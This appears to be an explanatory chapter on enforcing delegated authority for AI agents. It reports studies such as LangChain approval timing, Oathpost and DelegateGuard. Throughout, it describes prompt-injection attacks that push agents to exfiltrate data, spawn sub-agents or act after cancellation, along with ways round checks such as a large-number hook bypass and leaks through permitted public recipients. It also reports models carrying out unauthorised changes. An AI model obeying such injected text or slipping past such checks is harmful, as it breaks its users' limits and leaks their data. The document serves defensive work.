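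A single grant must also allow the action under all six limits. Suppose Mara has a second grant, for the sales contest, that lets the assistant share total sales figures with all sales staff. A careless check might find one grant that covers Acme's letters and another that names the sales staff, and so let the assistant send the letters to all of them. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, calls this evidence pooling. The paper demonstrates it only in constructed cases, so it isn't clear how often real systems make this mistake.

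### Checking again when the action takes effect

The delayed e-mail passed every check when the assistant put it in the queue on Wednesday. If nothing checks the grant again, the mail service will send it on Friday.

Santos-Grueiro found this gap in LangChain, a toolkit for building agents. Its approval feature shows a person the change an agent wants to make, waits for approval and then makes the change without checking whether the approval still holds. In tests with agents running on five models, the approval or the facts behind it changed during the wait. LangChain still made all 28 changes the agents had requested. In matching runs that added a check at the moment of the change, the system refused all 28. A more careful model wouldn't have helped, because the model had no turn between the approval and the change.

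Telling the agent about a change does help if it still has a turn in which to respond. In a separate study, agents worked through 18 invented tasks while someone withdrew an approval or altered a relevant fact. Each model had 36 runs. Without notice, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task with an unauthorised change in 25 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. When the agent received a notice, the counts fell to 1 and 0. But Mara may cancel after the assistant has finished its work, when a notice would come too late.

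Even if the check comes just before the send, Mara could cancel between the two, so the mail service has to check the grant and send the message in one indivisible step. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar requirement for calls that are still in progress when a grant ends.

This is harder if one system stores the grants and another sends the mail. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation:

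1. The grant system checks that the grant is still valid and issues a reservation for one exact message.
2. The reservation works once and expires soon, for example after a second.
3. The mail service uses up the reservation in the same step in which it sends the message.

If Mara cancels after the first step, the message can still go out until the reservation expires. Shorter reservations shorten that period but may expire before the work is done. In tests on two cloud machines, about 97% of actions on separate targets still succeeded when reservations lasted a tenth of a second.

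The refusals in these tests are unsurprising, because the protected service and the scoring applied the same rule. The tests are better evidence about the unprotected systems, which reported success for changes that nobody had authorised. The check covers only the facts listed in the policy, so it can't detect a change in any other fact.

### Where the check can sit

No single component has all the information needed for Mara's five decisions. Surapani and colleagues compare six places for an enforcement point and find a recurring trade-off. A check close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass, while a check close to the data is hard to bypass but often lacks the reason for the request.

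| Place | Information available | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Agent software, outside the model | The task, each step, the sub-agents and, with labels, the origin of text | Calls made by another route |
| Gateway in front of the tools | Tool, arguments and token | The task and the origin of text, unless the agent software passes them on |
| Proxy on the network | Destination and contents of a web request | Who delegated what to whom |
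| Sandbox around the program | Files, processes and network connections | Whether an e-mail serves the user's task |
| Service that holds the data or sends the mail | The exact resource and operation | Often everything about the caller except its credential |

The customer database should check the first request, because it can withhold the margin notes whatever the assistant asks for. The agent software can check the transfer to the formatter. A network proxy can stop the formatter from posting to an outside address, even if the formatter ignores the agent software. The mail service must make the final check on the delayed message. Stopping the margin notes from leaving by email requires both the agent software, which can track where the text came from, and the mail service, which controls whether it is sent.

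In a similar case from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The assistant proposes looking up the salary and e-mailing it. An enforcement point in the agent software can refuse both steps without recognising the text as an attack, because the user granted permission only to read the calendar and the proposals came from an invitation.

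A gateway in front of the mail service would receive a valid token and an outside address, but nothing to distinguish this message from one the user had requested. It would have to either refuse all outside mail or allow this message too. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks in several places.

A policy enforced in several places may not work the same way in each. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) tested this on Oathpost, a system Shaw built. One central component made every decision, and four others sent it requests: a wrapper in the agent software, an MCP gateway, a network proxy and a hook (a program that a coding agent runs before each tool call). In all 1,865 comparisons, the decision returned to the gateway, proxy or hook matched the wrapper's. The comparisons excluded test cases that the component could not express or for which it got no decision.

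Many cases did not reach that stage. The proxy could express 831 of the 859 cases about a request's destination, but the gateway and the hook could express only 3 each. None of the three could express more than 14 of the 336 cases about delegation. Shaw attributes most of the gaps for the gateway and the hook to how the tests configured them, so a better configuration could close many of them.

The gaps are dangerous because when a request arrives without a destination, Oathpost marks the rule about destinations as "not applicable" and allows the call. A company could write a correct list of permitted addresses, deploy it behind a gateway that doesn't report addresses, and still have no control over where data goes. A safer design would refuse any request that lacks a fact the grant depends on.

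Speed also varied by place. On one laptop, the median decision took 39.5 milliseconds from the wrapper and 91.8 milliseconds from the gateway. For a brief that needs 20 reads, the gateway would take about a second longer than the wrapper.

### How a grant loses its limits when it becomes a token

A service can apply only the limits that reach it. In the mail example from *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a policy that let an agent send one summary to Alice became a general permission to send mail. The same thing could happen to Mara's grant if the authorization server gave the assistant this token for the mail service:

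```json
{
  "sub": "mara",
  "act": { "sub": "renewal-assistant" },
  "scope": "mail.send",
  "aud": "https://mail.example.com/",
  "exp": "Friday 17:00"
}
```

The token is valid, and it names both parties. But most of the grant is missing:

| Limit in the grant | What is left in the token | What the mail service could accept |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose: the renewal brief | Nothing | A contest entry |
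| Resource: the brief | Nothing | The margin notes |
| Operation: send | "mail.send" | Sending only |
| Audience for the credential: the mail service | "aud" | No misuse at other services |
| Audience for the data: Mara and her team | Nothing | A message to anyone |
| Duration: until acceptance, cancellation or Friday | Friday only | A message after Mara cancels |
| Further delegation: only the brief's text | Nothing | A message from a sub-agent that was given the token |

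The survey expresses the missing requirement as

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

where P is the approved policy, M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that put it into practice, and E(M(P)) is everything those controls allow. The function α restates those effects in the policy's own terms, and ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy permits. In Mara's case, the token allows an e-mail to Acme's contact, which her grant doesn't, so the condition fails. A token that blocked some permitted messages would satisfy the condition, at the cost of useful work.

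A program can test this condition only if it has an accurate description of what each tool does. The survey suggests "effect contracts", which would list the resources a tool may read, what it may change, what data it may send and to whom. The test will miss any effect that a contract leaves out, and it may block harmless work if the contract lists an effect the tool can't produce.

Lost limits are also hard to notice from the decisions alone. In 217 cases, Shaw deliberately made the gateway, proxy and hook drop the arguments from requests. The decision stayed the same in 97 of them because the current policy didn't depend on the missing arguments. Only comparing the original request with the one that reached the decision component revealed the fault. An employer that tested only for correct decisions might therefore not discover the problem until after it tightened its policy.

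### How DelegateGuard represents and checks a grant

One way to avoid losing limits in a token is to keep the whole grant in the component that checks it. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, describe a research system that does this. The agent receives only an identifier that it can't forge, and the limits stay in a table outside the model. The system represents a grant as

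G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩

where

- h is the holder, the agent that may use the grant;
- p is the purpose;
- L is the set of labels on the data it may handle;
- O is the set of permitted operations;
- S is the set of permitted recipients, which the paper calls sinks;
- d is the number of further delegations allowed;
- r records whether someone has revoked the grant.

For Mara's formatter, h would be the formatter, p "renewal-brief/format", L the brief, O transforming and transmitting, S the assistant alone, and d zero. The grant has no expiry date, although Tran-Truong and colleagues say developers can add one. Until they do, something would have to revoke Mara's grant at 17:00 on Friday.

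Before each action that moves data, DelegateGuard checks six conditions, and all of them must hold:

1. The agent proposing the action is the grant's holder.
2. The action's purpose is the same as the grant's or falls under it.
3. The grant includes the operation.
4. The grant includes every label on the data.
5. The grant includes the recipient.
6. Nobody has revoked this grant or any grant above it in the chain.

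The formatter's attempt to post the brief to an outside address would satisfy every condition except the fifth, so DelegateGuard would refuse it. A delayed send after Mara's cancellation would fail the sixth. Passing on authority follows the rules of attenuation, with a smaller d at each step. Revoking a grant also ends every grant below it.

The purpose condition adds little protection by itself. DelegateGuard treats purposes as text, and "renewal-brief/format" counts as part of "renewal-brief" because it begins with the same words. An agent can therefore falsely claim a suitable purpose. When Tran-Truong and colleagues tested such claims, the attacker gained nothing because the limits on labels and recipients still applied.

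A "trusted adapter" issues the first grant in every chain. In the prototype, the adapter fills in a template for the type of task. A company could also use its own policy and ask the user to confirm. The programs that connect DelegateGuard to data sources label the data, so a language model doesn't have to classify it. By default, unlabelled data may not leave the company, and adding an outside recipient requires the user's confirmation or a company rule.

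DelegateGuard can't correct a mistake in the first grant. It can't detect that Mara's request for a brief didn't require access to every customer.

### What the DelegateGuard experiments measured

Tran-Truong and colleagues invented five office workflows: sorting e-mail, scheduling meetings, summarising a contract, reviewing code and updating a customer record. They placed malicious instructions in a tool's output, in shared memory or in a message between agents. The instructions were to send data outside, to create a sub-agent with extra authority or to act after someone had cancelled the task. Combining the five workflows, three channels and three violations gave 45 attacks, each paired with a legitimate task.

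DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 legitimate tasks. This shows that the code enforces the system's rules. Every attack broke one of those rules, so, as the researchers acknowledge, any correct version of the system would have blocked it.

They then gave the attacks to two small open models. Qwen2.5-7B proposed the action the attacker wanted in 42 of the 45 cases, and Llama-3.2-3B did so in 44. DelegateGuard blocked all of these proposals. Small models need an outside check because they follow such instructions so often, but larger current models might resist more of them.

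In a more realistic test, agents running on Qwen2.5-7B exchanged messages over several turns and could try again after a refusal. The test used a different set of 45 attacked workflows, combining the five tasks, three arrangements of agents and three channels. Data leaked in 38 of them (84.4%) without DelegateGuard and in 9 (20%) with it. The agents completed all 45 legitimate tasks. In one case, the model repeated a forbidden request right after DelegateGuard refused it, and DelegateGuard refused it again.

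All nine remaining leaks were in code review, where the agent was supposed to post its comments on a public repository. Each workflow had nine attacked runs, so every attacked code review leaked. The rate was 0.20 because one workflow in five had a public recipient. It could be much higher at a company whose agents often post in public, and might be zero at one whose agents never do.

The researchers also compared DelegateGuard with simpler defences. They wrote 26 attacks, most of which tried to misuse authority the agent already had, and ten further cases for the last two columns below:

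| Defence | Leaks in 26 attacks | Legitimate tasks blocked, of 5 | Sends allowed after cancellation, of 5 | Wrong data allowed to a permitted recipient, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| List of allowed recipients | 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Data labels | 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Output monitor | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DelegateGuard did no better than a list of allowed recipients at preventing leaks. It was better at stopping an agent that kept working after a cancellation or sent the wrong data to a permitted recipient. These are real weaknesses of a simple list, but the researchers wrote those ten cases to demonstrate them. The label-based defence was also a simplified form of information-flow control, so the comparison doesn't show that DelegateGuard outperforms full systems such as Fides.

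A mistake in the first grant did far more damage than any of the clever attacks. The researchers added one outside web address to the permitted recipients, as a developer might for convenience, and changed nothing else. DelegateGuard then allowed 30 of the original 45 attacks, and still blocked the other 15 because they involved cancelled tasks. Some other mistakes made the system too strict. When the grant left out permission to transmit data, the system blocked all 45 legitimate tasks. An employer would quickly notice that, whereas an unnecessary recipient causes no visible problem until someone exploits it.

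The researchers also ran the e-mail workflow on 517,401 real messages from Enron, the collapsed energy company. DelegateGuard allowed every message to go to the user and blocked every attempt to send one outside. This tests only scale, because the system decides from the labels and never reads the messages. Each decision took one or two microseconds, far less than in Oathpost, but that figure covers only the comparison, whereas Shaw's timings for Oathpost include network requests and writing an audit record.

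### Why a permitted public recipient can still leak data

The code review leaks follow from the design. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no check of this kind can prevent them. Their Proposition 1 concerns any check that decides from the holder, purpose, labels, operation, recipient and chain of grants, and ignores what a message contains and how long it is. If such a check permits a recipient that outsiders can observe, an agent can send that recipient any secret. The proof is short:

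1. Choose a recipient that the grant permits and outsiders can observe. There is then some harmless message that the check allows.
2. Replace the harmless text with a secret, but keep the same holder, purpose, labels, operation, recipient and chain of grants.
3. The check ignores the text, so all its inputs are the same as before and it must reach the same decision.
4. It allows the message, and an outsider reads the secret.

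If the decision is f(h, p, L, o, s, c), where o is the operation, s the recipient and c the chain of grants, then changing the text m can't change the result, because m isn't an input.

The second step assumes that the labels stay the same when the text changes. That is realistic if the agent declares the labels itself, as it could in some of the researchers' attacks. If trusted code attached the labels and carried them with the data, a secret from a different source would have a different label, and the check could refuse it. Better labels therefore reduce the problem, but it remains when the secret and the permitted text share a label, as two sentences from the same security report might.

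The recipient only has to be visible to someone who shouldn't learn the secret, even if it isn't public. In the earlier example of the draft attached to an e-mail, that person was Acme's contact.

Messages to permitted recipients of this kind also need a content check. Someone with the authority to release the data can declassify the specific message, or an output monitor can inspect each message before it leaves. The monitor in the DelegateGuard tests searched for a secret string the researchers had planted. It stopped every leak but also blocked four of the five legitimate tasks. In a larger set of scripted runs, agents completed 20% of legitimate tasks with the monitor, compared with 100% under DelegateGuard.

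Blocking those four tasks was probably unnecessary. They sent their results to the user or to an internal system, where the data was allowed to go. A company could use DelegateGuard for every action and the monitor only for recipients that outsiders can observe. In this benchmark, that should stop the leaks without blocking the four tasks. Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend combining the two kinds of check but haven't tested the combination. Real secrets are also harder to detect than a planted string, and the tests didn't measure how many more legitimate messages a monitor would block if it also had to catch reworded secrets.

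Larger models didn't change this pattern. In a smaller test of four open models with up to 72 billion parameters, 11% to 20% of attacks still leaked through the code review comments. The test didn't include any leading commercial models. A stronger model couldn't make DelegateGuard accept a forbidden recipient, but it might be better at hiding a secret in a permitted message or finding a way around the check.

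### Actions that never reach the check

DelegateGuard can refuse only what passes through it. If the formatter can open its own connection to the internet, it can post the brief without going through DelegateGuard. Tran-Truong and colleagues therefore say that a company must also block direct network access, and they exclude add-ons that have their own connections. Gateways have the same limitation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a gateway can't apply rules to what an agent reads from memory or does inside a code sandbox.

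An ordinary bug can also let an action skip the check. Shaw found one in Oathpost's hook for coding agents. Before getting a policy decision, the hook measured the size of the request with code that couldn't handle whole numbers of 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion) or more. If an agent included such a number, the hook treated the request as too large and skipped that step. The policy would have refused the call, but no component applied it.

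If the company had chosen to refuse calls whenever no decision was available, the hook refused the call. Under the default setting, the hook recorded no decision and only increased a count of missing records, so the call could go ahead if the coding agent's own permissions allowed it. An injected instruction could exploit this by telling the agent to add one large number to its request.

Shaw recommends the stricter setting, under which an outage in the checking system also stops the agents' work. Mara could write her brief by hand for an afternoon, so this setting suits her assistant. A hospital or a power company might need some actions to continue during an outage, and would have to decide in advance which ones an agent may take without a check.
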